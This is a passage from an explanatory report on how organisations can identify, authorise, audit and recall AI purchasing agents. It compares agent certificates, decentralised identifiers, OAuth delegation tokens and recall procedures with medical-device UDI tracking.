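The choice of issuer depends on who already has authority over the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that operate under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A company can issue credentials to its own agents, and a marketplace can vet its members' agents. The distributor has a harder job if the purchasing agent comes over the open internet from a vendor the distributor has never dealt with.

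*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) adds fields about agents to ordinary certificates. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) offers two options, one based on domain names and the other on security chips. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone may submit, and the IETF has endorsed neither.

Other groups use decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which their holders create from their own keys without asking a registrar. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) both present designs for such systems. KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) also builds on DIDs. The identity-verification company Vouched donated it to an industry foundation in March 2026, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026).

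| Model | Who vouches | What they check | What limits mass creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate with agent fields (Sharif) | A CA | The domain and the platform that sent the request; preferably the organisation too | The cost of another domain or organisation; CAs should also limit requests |
| Domain-anchored name (Drake) | The domain's owner | Control of the domain | The cost of another domain |
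| Hardware-anchored registry (Drake) | An accredited registrar | The manufacturer's certificate for a security chip | One chip for each identity |
| DID (Xu and colleagues; Ramil and colleagues) | Nobody for the identifier; an issuer for claims about the agent | Possession of the key, plus whatever the issuer checks | Almost nothing, unless an issuer checks who is behind the agent |
| KYA-OS (Decentralized Identity Foundation) | Issuers of identity and delegation credentials | The agent, the buyer and the buyer's permission | The issuer's checks on the buyer |

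**Certificates with agent fields.** Sharif's certificate would name the agent's owner and the platform that runs it, list its capabilities, such as `read_data` or `pay`, and give it a trust level from 0 to 4. Financial operations would require at least level 3. The CA must confirm that the organisation controls the domain in the agent's name, and should check the organisation itself using the existing procedures for organisation validation or extended validation.

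However, the CA has to check only that the capabilities are in the right format, not that they are true or appropriate. A certificate that lists `pay` would therefore contain the vendor's own claim with a CA's signature on it, and a distributor could easily mistake it for an independent finding. Sharif partly addresses this by forbidding relying parties to accept another domain's trust levels or capabilities unless they have specifically arranged to do so. An empty list is also risky because it leaves the agent with no restrictions beyond its trust level, so a vendor that forgets to fill it in gives the agent more power.

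The owner field has the Stripe problem as well. It contains only text, with no required registration number.

**Domain-anchored names.** Under Drake's simpler option, the vendor would publish a file on its website and then issue its own identities in a form such as `urn:aid:com.example-corp:id-7291045836`. Anyone who receives one can check that the domain's owner issues identities. This is close to domain validation and cheap enough for a small vendor.

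The vendor could create a million agents this way, but all their names would include the same domain, so the distributor can set one limit for the whole domain regardless of how many agents it has. The identities also depend on one company staying in business, and Drake tells relying parties to consider this dependence before they make long-term decisions.

**Hardware-anchored registries.** Many computers contain a security chip with a private key that nobody can copy out of it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for that key. In Drake's registry, a registrar would check this certificate and record a fingerprint of the key, so that each chip could support only one identity. The structure copies the domain name system, with an authority that sets policy, operators that keep the databases and competing registrars that deal with customers. The authority does not exist yet, so nobody may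 yet issue identities in the shared registry.

A chip makes it harder to create identities in bulk, but it does not identify who is responsible for an agent. The operator's email address is optional, and Drake explicitly allows agents without a human operator. The approach also works poorly for agents in data centres, where hundreds of copies may share one machine. Most of these would fall into the registry's lower tiers. In the "virtual" tier, whoever runs the virtual machines can create as many software chips as they like, and the "declared" tier requires no hardware.

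A decentralised identifier (DID) needs no registrar, so an agent can have one as soon as its software generates a key. Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents poorly because they are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that do not trust each other. The web is a partial counterexample, since browsers and websites have no contract with each other but have relied on central certificate authorities for decades.

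A DID shows only that today's key holder is the same as yesterday's. Proving anything more requires an issuer to sign a statement about the agent, called a verifiable credential. In their security analysis, Xu and colleagues assume that the issuer does its job correctly, which the CA incidents suggest is a large assumption. Their experiments on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain found that fees stayed below one US dollar, which helps attackers as well as honest users.

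Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. As a partial defense, they propose tying each agent cryptographically to a responsible human. But they would accept a simple DID as the human's identifier, and one person could create thousands of those too, so somebody would still have to check that a real and distinct person is behind each one.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation reports demonstrations of KYA-OS in which agents bought goods for consumers, and the merchant could verify the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission. KYA-OS has three levels. The lowest accepts existing login systems, the middle one adds full DID verification, delegation and revocation, and the highest adds audit records that nobody can alter. The web's three certificate levels reflect how carefully someone checked the applicant, but the KYA-OS levels describe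 an organisation's technology, so a merchant that accepts a level 3 agent would still need to ask who verified the buyer and how.

### What a thousand identities would cost

The distributor can compare these models by working out what an attacker would pay. If it ships the first $500 of goods to any new customer on credit, a thousand fake customers could take $500,000 worth.

| Identity | Assumed cost of each | Cost of 1,000 |
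|---|---|---|
| DID | Under $1 | Under $1,000 |
| Domain name | $10 | $10,000 |
| Security key with its own chip | $50 | $50,000 |
| Company with an EV certificate | $177, as Carroll paid | $177,000 |

The attacker would make a profit with every kind of identity. If the distributor cut the credit to $100, the thousand companies would cost more than the attacker could steal with them, but the other three kinds of identity would still be profitable. So vetting alone cannot protect the distributor, which also needs to give new customers little credit and raise the limit as they pay their bills.

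The table leaves out another advantage of companies over DIDs, which may leave nothing but keys. Incorporating a thousand companies creates a thousand public records with addresses and filing dates, and an investigator can look for patterns in them.

### Binding an agent to someone who can answer for it

An AI agent is not a legal entity, so the distributor cannot sue or invoice it. Chan and colleagues (2025) use "identity binding" to mean verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare this to how number plates and registries connect cars to drivers.

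If an employee uses an agent at work, the manager who reviews its actions and the company may share responsibility, and an insurer might agree to cover some of the losses. Existing logins usually identify only the user. Chan and colleagues note that agents have no comparable system for identifying these other parties or for dealing with each other.

For the purchasing agent, the most practical arrangement is to vet the vendor thoroughly and let the vendor vouch for its own agents. A CA might take days to check a company, which is acceptable once a year but too slow for a sub-agent that exists for three minutes. The vendor knows which copies it has started and can give each one a credential in seconds. The distributor would then hold the vendor responsible for all of them, including any it should not have vouched for. The hospital group would have to separately sign the agent's permission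 to buy, since the vendor has no authority to grant it.

Sharif's draft would not let an agent use its certificate to sign others, so a parent agent would have to request a new certificate from the issuer for each sub-agent it starts. This prevents a hijacked agent from creating other trusted agents on its own, but it also makes every short-lived sub-agent depend on a working connection to the issuer.

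### Linking a person's activity through an agent

The same credentials that help a distributor find a vendor could help companies track a private person. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An ordinary search shows that somebody looked at flights, while the agent's instructions also reveal the reason, the budget and the medical condition. If the agent uses one identifier everywhere, the airline, the hotel and a data broker could combine what they know.

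In Drake's registry, accountability conflicts directly with privacy. Its identifiers are permanent so that an agent's reputation stays attached to it, but a tracking company would want permanent identifiers too.

One reply is to give the agent a separate identifier for each service. OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to one website with an account from another, already supports this. An identity provider can calculate the identifier like this:

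`identifier = hash(service name + account number + secret value)`

A hash is a practically irreversible calculation that turns any input into a string of fixed length. The airline gets the same string each time the agent returns, so it can recognise a good customer or block a bad one. The hotel gets a different string, and without the secret value the two companies cannot tell that the strings refer to the same customer. If the provider gives each verified person only one account, nobody can collect a thousand identifiers at the same airline.

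The identity provider can still link all the separate identifiers. This is useful when several services complain about the same agent, but it gives the provider a detailed picture of people's lives. Separate identifiers also don't stop services from matching records that share a delivery address or card number.

Another reply is to keep the person's name with an intermediary that reveals it only for good reason. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet providers, which can give the police information about a customer during a criminal investigation. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to do this for agents. The service would need rules about who may ask and what counts as a good reason, and its records would be valuable to thieves and to governments that want to watch their citizens. A service that stored less information, for example one that confirmed only that a real person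 is responsible for the agent, could do less harm.

A service often does not need to know who is behind an agent. Flanagan points out that an agent can show it has the authority to do something without identifying whoever gave it that authority. A bank might sign a statement that the agent can spend up to $300, and a shop could accept it without learning the customer's name. Such statements do not prevent Sybil attacks by themselves, because one person's thousand nameless agents would look like a thousand customers. They work better when each person also has a single identifier at each service.

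The hospital group has little reason to hide its identity from the distributor, since it is an organisation and wants the catheters delivered to its own address. Its vendor may have commercial secrets, though. Sharif warns that certificates can reveal how many agents a company runs and what they do, particularly if CAs publish them in public logs. One option in the draft is to name a subsidiary instead of the parent company. The distributor would then see an unfamiliar company name and need the registration number to find out who was behind it.

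## Getting organisations to record identifiers and find faulty versions

Registration numbers and run numbers help the distributor later only if people store them in searchable records. In the US, medical device manufacturers have had to print UDIs on labels since 2014, but no general federal rule made hospitals record the codes when they treated patients.

### Labels without a duty to scan them

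FDA's 2013 rule began with the devices that could do the most harm.

| Labels needed a UDI from | Devices |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2014 | Class III, the highest-risk class |
| 24 September 2015 | Other implants, and devices that support or sustain life |
| 24 September 2016 | Remaining class II devices |
| 24 September 2018 | Class I devices, though FDA put off enforcement until September 2022 |

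Companies could keep selling stock labelled before each deadline for three years after it. Many patients who received implants before these deadlines have devices with no UDI, so their hospitals have to rely on older model and serial numbers.

A few devices come under stricter rules. FDA can order a manufacturer to track a product, such as a pacemaker, all the way to the patient. Hospitals must then tell the manufacturer who received each unit, and the manufacturer must be able to give FDA those details within ten working days. Tracking doesn't require anyone to scan a UDI, because a serial number is enough. But FDA orders tracking product by product, and has never required it for most of the devices a hospital uses.

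For everything else, a UDI can end up in several kinds of record, or in none of them.

| Record | What it can show | Position of the UDI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock system | What the hospital bought and where it is stored | Staff scan it if that suits the hospital's own stock control |
| Health record | Which patient received the device | Certification rules have required software to hold the UDIs of implants, but staff still have to enter them |
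| Insurance claim | How patients with one model fare across many hospitals | The electronic claim format that became mandatory in 2012 has no dedicated field |
| Adverse-event report | Which product failed | Hospitals must include it if they reasonably know it |

These records are not linked automatically. A storeroom clerk may scan a box on delivery, and a nurse in the operating theatre may then peel a sticker off the inner packaging and put it in the patient's file. If the hospital later scans that page, it gets only an image, which a computer cannot easily search by lot number. The codes on the box and the sticker may also differ, because a box of ten has a different DI from a single item. Bone screws often arrive in theatre loose, in a tray that the hospital has sterilised itself, so they have no label to scan.

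A stock system alone can show only that the hospital once owned the device, so someone needs the health record to find the patient.

### New rules for hospitals and their software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software in the US. One criterion, set out in ONC's *Implantable device list* (2024), requires the software to record the UDIs of a patient's implants. This requirement applies to software developers, so a hospital can buy certified software and leave the device list empty.

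In December 2025 ONC proposed in the Federal Register to drop the criterion, along with many others. Respondents to earlier government requests for comment had complained that certification was rigid and costly. One suggested to the Office of Management and Budget that it remove criteria that were "redundant, or valueless". According to the National Law Review, the implant criterion was on the list because it seemed to duplicate USCDI, a core data set that already defines the information certified software must make available.

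That is a reasonable argument about software design, but it doesn't address empty fields. The proposal also described some criteria as "widely adopted" because certified products had to include them, and 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having a certified product in 2021. Those percentages show how many had the software, not how often anyone scans an implant.

ONC released the final rule in October 2026. It cuts 14 of the health IT certification program's 60 criteria, revises seven, and is expected to save $1.5 billion, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC had proposed removing more than 20 criteria. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

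In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants to build future requirements around FHIR, a standard through which programs request health records. It expects AI systems to combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to outside data. An AI agent could then search a hospital's records for a recalled implant in seconds, but it would find only the implants that staff had recorded.

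Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, has more influence over what staff record because it pays the hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, proposed a reporting measure on UDIs for implants in April 2026, according to the American Hospital Association. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that CMS adopted the measure in a final rule that summer and that it starts in 2027. The same rule sets payments for about 3,005 acute care hospitals, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026).

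In a separate program, Medicare withholds a quarter of a hospital's annual payment increase if the hospital does not report data on the quality of care, according to CMS (2026). The UDI measure comes twelve years after the first labels and covers only implants, so it excludes infusion pumps and catheters.

The European Union's 2017 medical device regulation requires hospitals to store the UDIs of the highest-risk implants, preferably electronically. Member states must encourage hospitals to do the same for other devices, and may require it. Most patients with implants also receive a card that identifies the device, so they can check a recall notice themselves even if the hospital has lost its record.

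The EU's database, EUDAMED, has taken longer. The EU planned to have it working in 2020, but the European Commission did not declare the first four of its six modules ready until November 2025. Those four became compulsory on 28 May 2026. In one of them, manufacturers register devices and their UDIs. They had until 28 November 2026 to add most products they were already selling. The module for reporting serious incidents and recalls was not among the four. Hospitals cannot use EUDAMED or GUDID to find out where any unit is.

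### From the recall notice to the last unit

In a recall, a company finds and corrects or removes every unit of a faulty product. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that one lot of pacemaker leads, the wires that connect a pacemaker to the heart, has weak insulation. Under US rules the recall would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer works out which lots have the fault. It has ten working days from the start of the recall to report to FDA.
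2. It looks up who bought those lots and sends them a notice with the model, lot and serial numbers. Distributors that resold any leads are expected to pass the notice on.
3. Each hospital compares the notice with its purchase records, searches its shelves and sets aside any leads it finds.
4. The hospital searches its health records for patients who have already received one.
5. Doctors contact those patients. Taking out a lead can be more dangerous than leaving it in, so they may decide only to monitor it.
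6. The hospital tells the manufacturer what it found. The manufacturer chases the hospitals that have not replied and checks a sample of the others.
7. FDA closes the recall once it considers that the company has made all reasonable efforts.

A recall can therefore end with units still missing. FDA grades recalls by danger, with class I the most serious. This is the reverse of its device classes, where class I has the lowest risk.

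The search can stall at the second step if the manufacturer does not know its final customers, because a UDI does not contain their addresses. Philips recalled several million breathing machines in June 2021 because foam inside them could break down and patients could inhale the particles. Equipment suppliers had delivered many of the machines to patients' homes. In March 2022 FDA ordered Philips to notify patients properly because it had found the company's efforts over the previous nine months inadequate.

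For implants, the weak point is more often the fourth step. Each earlier failure to record something reduces what the hospital can find, and the losses multiply. In this invented example, a manufacturer has sold 1,000 leads from the faulty lot and surgeons have implanted all of them:

| Stage | Share that passes | Leads left |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital recorded the code at purchase | 90% | 900 |
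| Staff recorded it again when they used the lead | 60% of those | 540 |
| They entered it in a searchable field | 70% of those | 378 |

The hospitals can trace 38% of the leads to a patient, even though most staff did their part at every stage. Perfect purchase records would raise the number of traceable leads only from 378 to 420. Making every recorded code searchable would raise it to 540, and scanning every lead at the operating table to 630. A hospital with money for one improvement should generally spend it on the stage with the lowest percentage.

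The average can also hide large differences between hospitals. If one hospital scans everything and another scans nothing, the first hospital's records don't help the second hospital's patients. The second hospital can still warn everyone who received that model of lead during the relevant months, but if the faulty lot made up a fifth of those leads, four out of five warnings would go to people whose leads were fine.

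### Recalling a version of an agent

Suppose revision 17 of the purchasing agent contains a badly edited prompt that makes it misread pack sizes. A ward that needs 40 catheters, which is one box, receives 40 boxes. Every copy is genuine and has valid credentials, and the hospital group authorised the agent to buy catheters. Cancelling one copy's credential would stop only that copy. To recall the version, the vendor has to list every place where revision 17 is running or has run.

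A recall could take these steps:

1. The vendor gives revisions 16, 17 and 18 the same test orders to find out which of them have the fault.
2. It lists every copy that ran a faulty revision, including copies on customers' own servers, copies that resellers supplied and paused sessions that somebody could reopen.
3. It stops those copies or moves them to a sound revision.
4. It checks what they left behind, such as orders, saved notes and tasks they gave to sub-agents.
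5. It sends each distributor the run numbers concerned, so that the distributor can hold shipments.
6. It asks customers to confirm that they have made the change, and tests a sample.

The third step is much easier for AI agents than for pacemaker leads. If the vendor hosts every copy, it can replace them all in minutes. Copies on customers' machines are more like medical devices, since the vendor may not know about them and the customer has to act.

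The fourth step is harder. Moving the agent back to revision 16 does not cancel an order that revision 17 has already placed, and it may not fix the agent. If revision 17 saved the wrong pack size in the agent's memory, revision 16 could read it and make the same mistake. The vendor has to inspect or clear those memories, which requires a record of which runs wrote to them.

The distributor's part depends on how it stored the identifier. If its order system has separate fields for the release and the revision, a clerk can find the affected orders with one search:

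`agent = "restock.vendor.example/4" AND rev = 17`

If the system kept only the vendor's name, the clerk has to check every order from that vendor. If it put the whole identifier in a free-text comment, a search may work, but only if every order used the same format. A vendor can send a complete, correct identifier with every order and find out months later that its customers' software discarded most of it.

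Tracing takes more steps if the fault is in the underlying model. The model's developer knows which companies use a given version, each vendor knows which of its agents relied on it, and only the distributors know which orders they shipped as a result. Suppose the developer can reach 95% of the affected vendors, 70% of those vendors can identify the affected runs, and distributors can match half of those runs to orders. If orders are spread evenly, about 33% of the affected orders can be traced. If the developer published the model's weights for anyone to download, it has no complete list of who uses the model.

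Even a vendor that keeps good records may record the wrong model. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described. A vendor that runs the weights itself can compute a hash of the files and store it with each run, but one that reaches the model over the internet has to rely on the version name the developer reports.

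### Checking whether the list is complete

To find gaps in its list, the vendor needs to compare it with one that someone else compiled, and the distributors have one. Checking the entries already on its own list cannot show which are missing.

Suppose the vendor's records show 400 runs of revision 17. The distributor's orders contain 250 different run numbers from that revision, but only 200 of them appear in the vendor's records. The vendor has therefore missed 50 of the 250 runs it can check, or 20%. If its records are equally incomplete elsewhere, the 400 runs are 80% of the total, and the true number is about 500:

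`estimated total = 400 × 250 / 200 = 500`

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate is reliable only if a run's chance of being in the vendor's records doesn't depend on whether it ordered from this distributor, which could easily be false. If all the missing runs were on one hospital's own servers, and that hospital buys only from this distributor, the vendor's records could be complete everywhere else. The vendor should check which runs are missing before trusting the estimate.

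Vendors and distributors could run this comparison as a drill before anything goes wrong. The distributor would pick a revision and a week, and the vendor would have a day to list the runs of that revision in that week. The distributor would learn more from this than from asking whether the vendor keeps logs, since nearly every vendor will say it does.

### How many organisations could produce such a list

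The best available figures concern credentials, and they are discouraging. They show that 21.9% of organisations have separate identities for agents and 45.6% have shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a third group, whose agents use credentials inherited from people. If each organisation falls into exactly one group, the third is the remaining 32.5%.

Otsuka and colleagues took these figures from another source. They give no sample size or question wording beside the figures, so it is unclear whether a company with one well-registered agent and fifty unregistered ones would count among the 21.9%. If respondents could choose several answers, the 32.5% would be wrong.

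The three arrangements would nonetheless lead to very different recalls. With a shared key, ten agents appear in the logs as one, and an investigator may be unable to tell the faulty agent's orders from the others'. With an inherited login, the agent's orders look as if an employee placed them, so the investigator may not realise an agent was involved. A separate identity avoids both problems, but it does not show which version of the agent was running. A company could give every agent its own account and keep no record of which prompt each account was using in January.

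Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. This category is much broader than AI agents and includes the accounts and keys that ordinary programs use, so the ratio does not show how many agents a company has. But it suggests that agents would be hard to pick out later if nobody labelled them at the start.

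Several companies sell tools for this. Astrix looks for existing non-human accounts and scores their risk. RadiantOne matches records across separate identity systems so that an agent does not end up in several partial inventories. Saviynt manages human and machine accounts together. Otsuka and colleagues observe that such tools assume there is already a trustworthy identity to manage. For example, a scan might find an API key without revealing that ten agents share it.

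### Who has a reason to pay for recording

Hospitals were slow to record UDIs partly because much of the benefit goes to others. The hospital has to buy scanners, connect its stock system to its health records and use nurses' time, while manufacturers get quicker recalls, researchers get better data and patients avoid harm that may be years away. Hospitals can also bill accurately and throw away less expired stock, but they can get most of that benefit by scanning in the storeroom. Only the scan at the operating table connects the device to the patient. A Medicare measure helps because it ties money to that scan, which hospitals have the least reason to do on their own.

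Storing ag^ents' identifiers costs little. The purchasing agent's full identifier is 72 characters long, so a distributor that received a million orders a year would need about 72 megabytes to store them. Most of the expense comes from changing order systems to accept the new fields, and from keeping old prompts and settings so that people can still look up what "revision 17" contained a year later.

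The vendor has mixed motives. Detailed records let it recall one revision instead of shutting down the whole product, and its engineers need them to find the fault. But a precise list of bad orders is also a list of possible claims against the vendor. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has set up a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract law still applies, but a vendor that is unsure whether it would have to pay for an agent's mistakes may prefer not to document them in detail.

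The hospital group wants good records because it receives the unwanted catheters, but it may never see the run numbers. It could ask for a copy of each order's identifier, much as European patients receive an implant card, so that it wouldn't have to depend on the vendor's records in a dispute.

The distributor is in the strongest position to insist, because it has to take back the 39 surplus boxes and can refuse an order before any goods leave the warehouse. A small distributor might lose the sale to a less demanding competitor, so the requirement would work better if a large hospital group or an industry body adopted it for everyone. The contract could require the vendor to list all affected orders within one working day of finding a fault, and to pay for the return of any goods from orders it left off the list.

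## Authenticating an agent and its authority at another organisation

Even if the vendor agrees to list every faulty order, a fraudster could send the distributor an order with a copied run number, so the distributor has to check each order when it arrives.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a service has to authenticate the software calling it and separately confirm that somebody gave that software authority to act. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard.

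Suppose a copy of the purchasing agent starts at 09:15 on 4 December 2026 and sets out to buy 4,000 catheters at $2 each.

### Proving which copy is calling

The new copy has no credential yet. If the vendor uses the SPIFFE framework, the copy gets one roughly as follows:

1. The vendor's identity service examines where the copy is running, including the machine and the program files, and compares this with a list of approved software.
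2. Software on that machine generates a key pair, and the private key stays there.
3. The identity service signs a short-lived document that binds the public key to a name, such as `spiffe://vendor.example/restock/4/17/7f3a91c2`.
4. Before the document expires, the service replaces it with a new one under the same name.

The name ends with the release, revision and run number from the agent's identifier, so the distributor can tell this copy from the others.

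The document can be a certificate, which the copy can use to connect to the distributor by mutual TLS. Only the website proves its name in an ordinary secure connection, but in mutual TLS the caller also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key.

Mutual TLS has a practical drawback. Many websites receive their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, which ends the caller's encrypted connection and opens another one to the site. The distributor's order system would then receive the agent's certificate details only if Cloudflare passed them on.

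Signing the request itself avoids this. The agent computes a signature over chosen parts of the request, such as the address, the time and a hash of the order, and sends it with the request. This method, HTTP Message Signatures, is the basis of Web Bot Auth, a proposed way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a directory at a web address, and Cloudflare explains that a website fetches this directory to verify the signatures. The signature protects only the parts it covers. If the agent leaves out the hash of the order, someone handling the request in transit could change 4,000 to 40,000 in the order and the signature would still be valid.

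Web Bot Auth suits visits to public web pages. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes a bot that works for one company from an agent that books a flight for whoever is using it. The airline can use a signature from the agent's platform to identify the platform, but not the customer who wants the flight. South treats Web Bot Auth as a basic level of trust for the open web, and expects services with private data to require proof of delegated authority too.

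SPIFFE has a different limit. Its identity service can vouch for a copy because the vendor controls the machines the copy runs on, but the distributor can't see those machines and has to trust the vendor that the service checked them properly. South concludes that this kind of identity does not extend naturally to organisations that share no infrastructure. The distributor can still accept the vendor's public keys under a contract, but it learns only that the vendor vouched for this copy.

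### A token with separate fields for the user and the agent

The agent also needs to show that the hospital group authorised the purchase. In OAuth, it does this with an access token, a short piece of data that an authorisation server issues. In this invented example the hospital group runs that server, and the distributor has agreed in advance to accept its tokens. The server signs the following contents:

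```
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospitals.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.distributor.example",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager-12",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://vendor.example/restock/4/17/7f3a91c2" },
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "purchase", "goods": "catheters", "limit_usd": 10000 }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm3v...x8A" },
  "jti": "58213",
  "exp": 1796376600
}
```

The `sub` field names the manager whose authority the agent is using, and `act` names the agent. When the order arrives, the distributor should check:

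- **Issuer (`iss`).** The signature on the token matches the public key of the hospital group's server.
- **Audience (`aud`).** The token is for this distributor. Otherwise another supplier that received a token could use it here.
- **Agent (`act`).** The name matches the one in the agent's own certificate, and the distributor has not blocked that agent.
- **Key (`cnf`).** The fingerprint matches the key the agent is using now.
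- **Authority (`authorization_details`).** The order is for catheters and costs $8,000, which is under the $10,000 limit.
- **Use (`jti`).** Nobody has used token number 58213 before.
- **Expiry (`exp`).** It is not yet 09:30, which is what the long number means in the format computers use for time.

Checking the agent's key matters most if the token leaks. An ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who holds it. NIST recommends methods such as Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the caller must also sign something with the private key tied to the token. A thief who finds a token protected this way in a log file can't use it without the agent's private key.

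The number is also single-use, so a hijacked agent could place only one bad order with this token. South suggests restricting credentials to a fixed number of operations, because an agent can do a great deal of harm in fifteen minutes.

If the hospital suddenly needs $15,000 worth of catheters, the agent has to ask for more authority. A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets it send a request to the manager's phone and carry on with other work while it waits. But a manager who receives fifty such requests a day may stop reading them. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send one login prompt after another until the victim approves one to make them stop. It is safer for the hospital to set a sensible limit in advance and have the agent ask only about unusual orders.

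Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record of what the buyer wanted. The user first signs a general instruction, the "intent mandate", and then approves the particular purchase by signing a "cart mandate". For tasks the user has authorised in advance, the agent may produce the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the intent mandate. This suits unattended tasks such as restocking, but it means that the agent, whose judgement is in doubt, signs the approval for its own purchase.

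### Why agents should not log in as people

The agent could avoid most of this work by logging in to the distributor's website with the manager's password. The website would need no changes, and the order would go through. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials.

South's paper calls this impersonation and argues that delegation should replace it. The main objection is that the agent's orders would look like the manager's own, so if the hospital group later disputed one, neither side could show whether a person or a program had placed it. The agent would also have all of the manager's permissions, including any to change delivery addresses or view other departments' orders. The distributor also could not block the agent without locking out the manager.

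The problem is worst for agents that operate a website by clicking and typing. They bypass the checks that a company builds into its programming interfaces, and South considers their actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

Delegation takes more effort, however, because the hospital group has to run an authorisation server that can issue these tokens, and the distributor has to write software that checks them. A manager in a hurry will use the password if delegation takes a month to set up. NIST similarly concludes that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

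### Narrowing authority for a sub-agent

Suppose the purchasing agent first uses another company's agent to compare catheter prices. The price agent needs to see the hospital group's contract prices at the distributor, but it does not need to buy anything. If the purchasing agent passed on its own token and key, the price agent could place orders too.

Under a standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the purchasing agent instead asks the hospital group's server for a second, weaker token.

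| Field | Purchasing agent's token | Price agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| User | Purchasing manager | Purchasing manager |
| Agent | Purchasing agent | Price agent, with the purchasing agent listed behind it |
| Authority | Buy catheters for up to $10,000 | Read catheter prices |
| Expires | 09:30 | 09:20 |

The distributor can see who is calling, who hired that agent and whose authority started the chain. The hospital group's server can refuse to issue a token that grants more than the first one did. But every handover requires a call to the server, which adds a delay, and nobody can delegate if the server is down.

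Other token formats let an agent narrow its own authority without contacting anyone. One of these, the macaroon, ends with a tag that the issuer calculates from the token's contents and a secret key. To add a restriction, the agent writes it at the end and calculates a new tag from the old one:

`new tag = HMAC(old tag, "read prices only")`

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret as input, and here the old tag is that secret. The agent passes on the new tag but not the old one. The price agent cannot delete the restriction, because it would need the old tag, which it cannot compute from the new one. Someone with the issuer's secret key can check the new tag by repeating each step from the beginning.

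This is awkward for the distributor, since anyone with the secret key can also create new tokens. The hospital group would have to share the key or check every token itself. Another format, Biscuits, avoids this problem by using public keys. Cancellation is a problem for both formats, and South calls it largely unsolved. If the hospital group withdraws the purchasing agent's authority, it may not know about the weaker tokens the agent has already handed out.

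Certificates can carry similar limits. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes that each agent's certificate state the most sensitive access it may have, the models it may run and how many further levels of agents it may create. A sub-agent's limits can never be looser than its parent's, and the number of further levels must fall with each new level. If the purchasing agent may create two levels, its sub-agent may create at most one, and the next agent none.

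Under existing schemes, an agent's certificate stays valid when the agent gains new tools. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's full tool list in the certificate and refusing access when the current list no longer matches it. For tools whose source code is secret, however, the hash covers only the public description, including the name and version, so a supplier could change such a tool's behaviour without changing the hash.

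Several parts of a multi-step handover still had no widely deployed standard when South's paper appeared in October 2025:

- verifying a whole chain of agents that belong to different companies, and not just the last agent in it;
- narrowing authority at each step when the companies share no central server;
- cancelling authority that an agent has already passed on;
- letting one agent serve several people who have different permissions.

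By August 2026 there had been some progress on the first two. NIST described two relevant specifications, both of which it presented as work in progress. Transaction Tokens carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets one company's login system confirm a user's identity to another company's authorisation server, which would help if the distributor preferred to issue its own tokens.

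### Standards at the end of 2026

In their February 2026 concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues leave outside agents for later. Their proposed use cases are agents that help a company's own office staff, security teams and software developers. But they ask the public how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and both questions apply equally when an agent from one company deals with another.

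The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk. In the August post that drew on these responses, NIST said that enterprises could already use SPIFFE and OAuth for many purposes. It was less confident about agents acting for consumers, because a business has little control over their identities and may be unable to tell them from people. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

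The August post promised a follow-up on the principles of a durable design. Booth and three colleagues published it on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Vendors are not required to follow blog posts or concept papers.

Most of the detailed technical work happens at the IETF, which also maintains OAuth. The table shows how far the main pieces had got.

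| Standard or proposal | Use in the catheter order | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives the running copy a name and a key | Usable now |
| OAuth 2.0 with DPoP | Carries the hospital group's authority and ties it to a key | Usable now |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Signs the order itself | Published specification |
| Web Bot Auth | Standardises how agents sign web requests and publish keys | IETF working group draft |
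| WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) | Identifies software as it moves between systems | IETF working group drafts |
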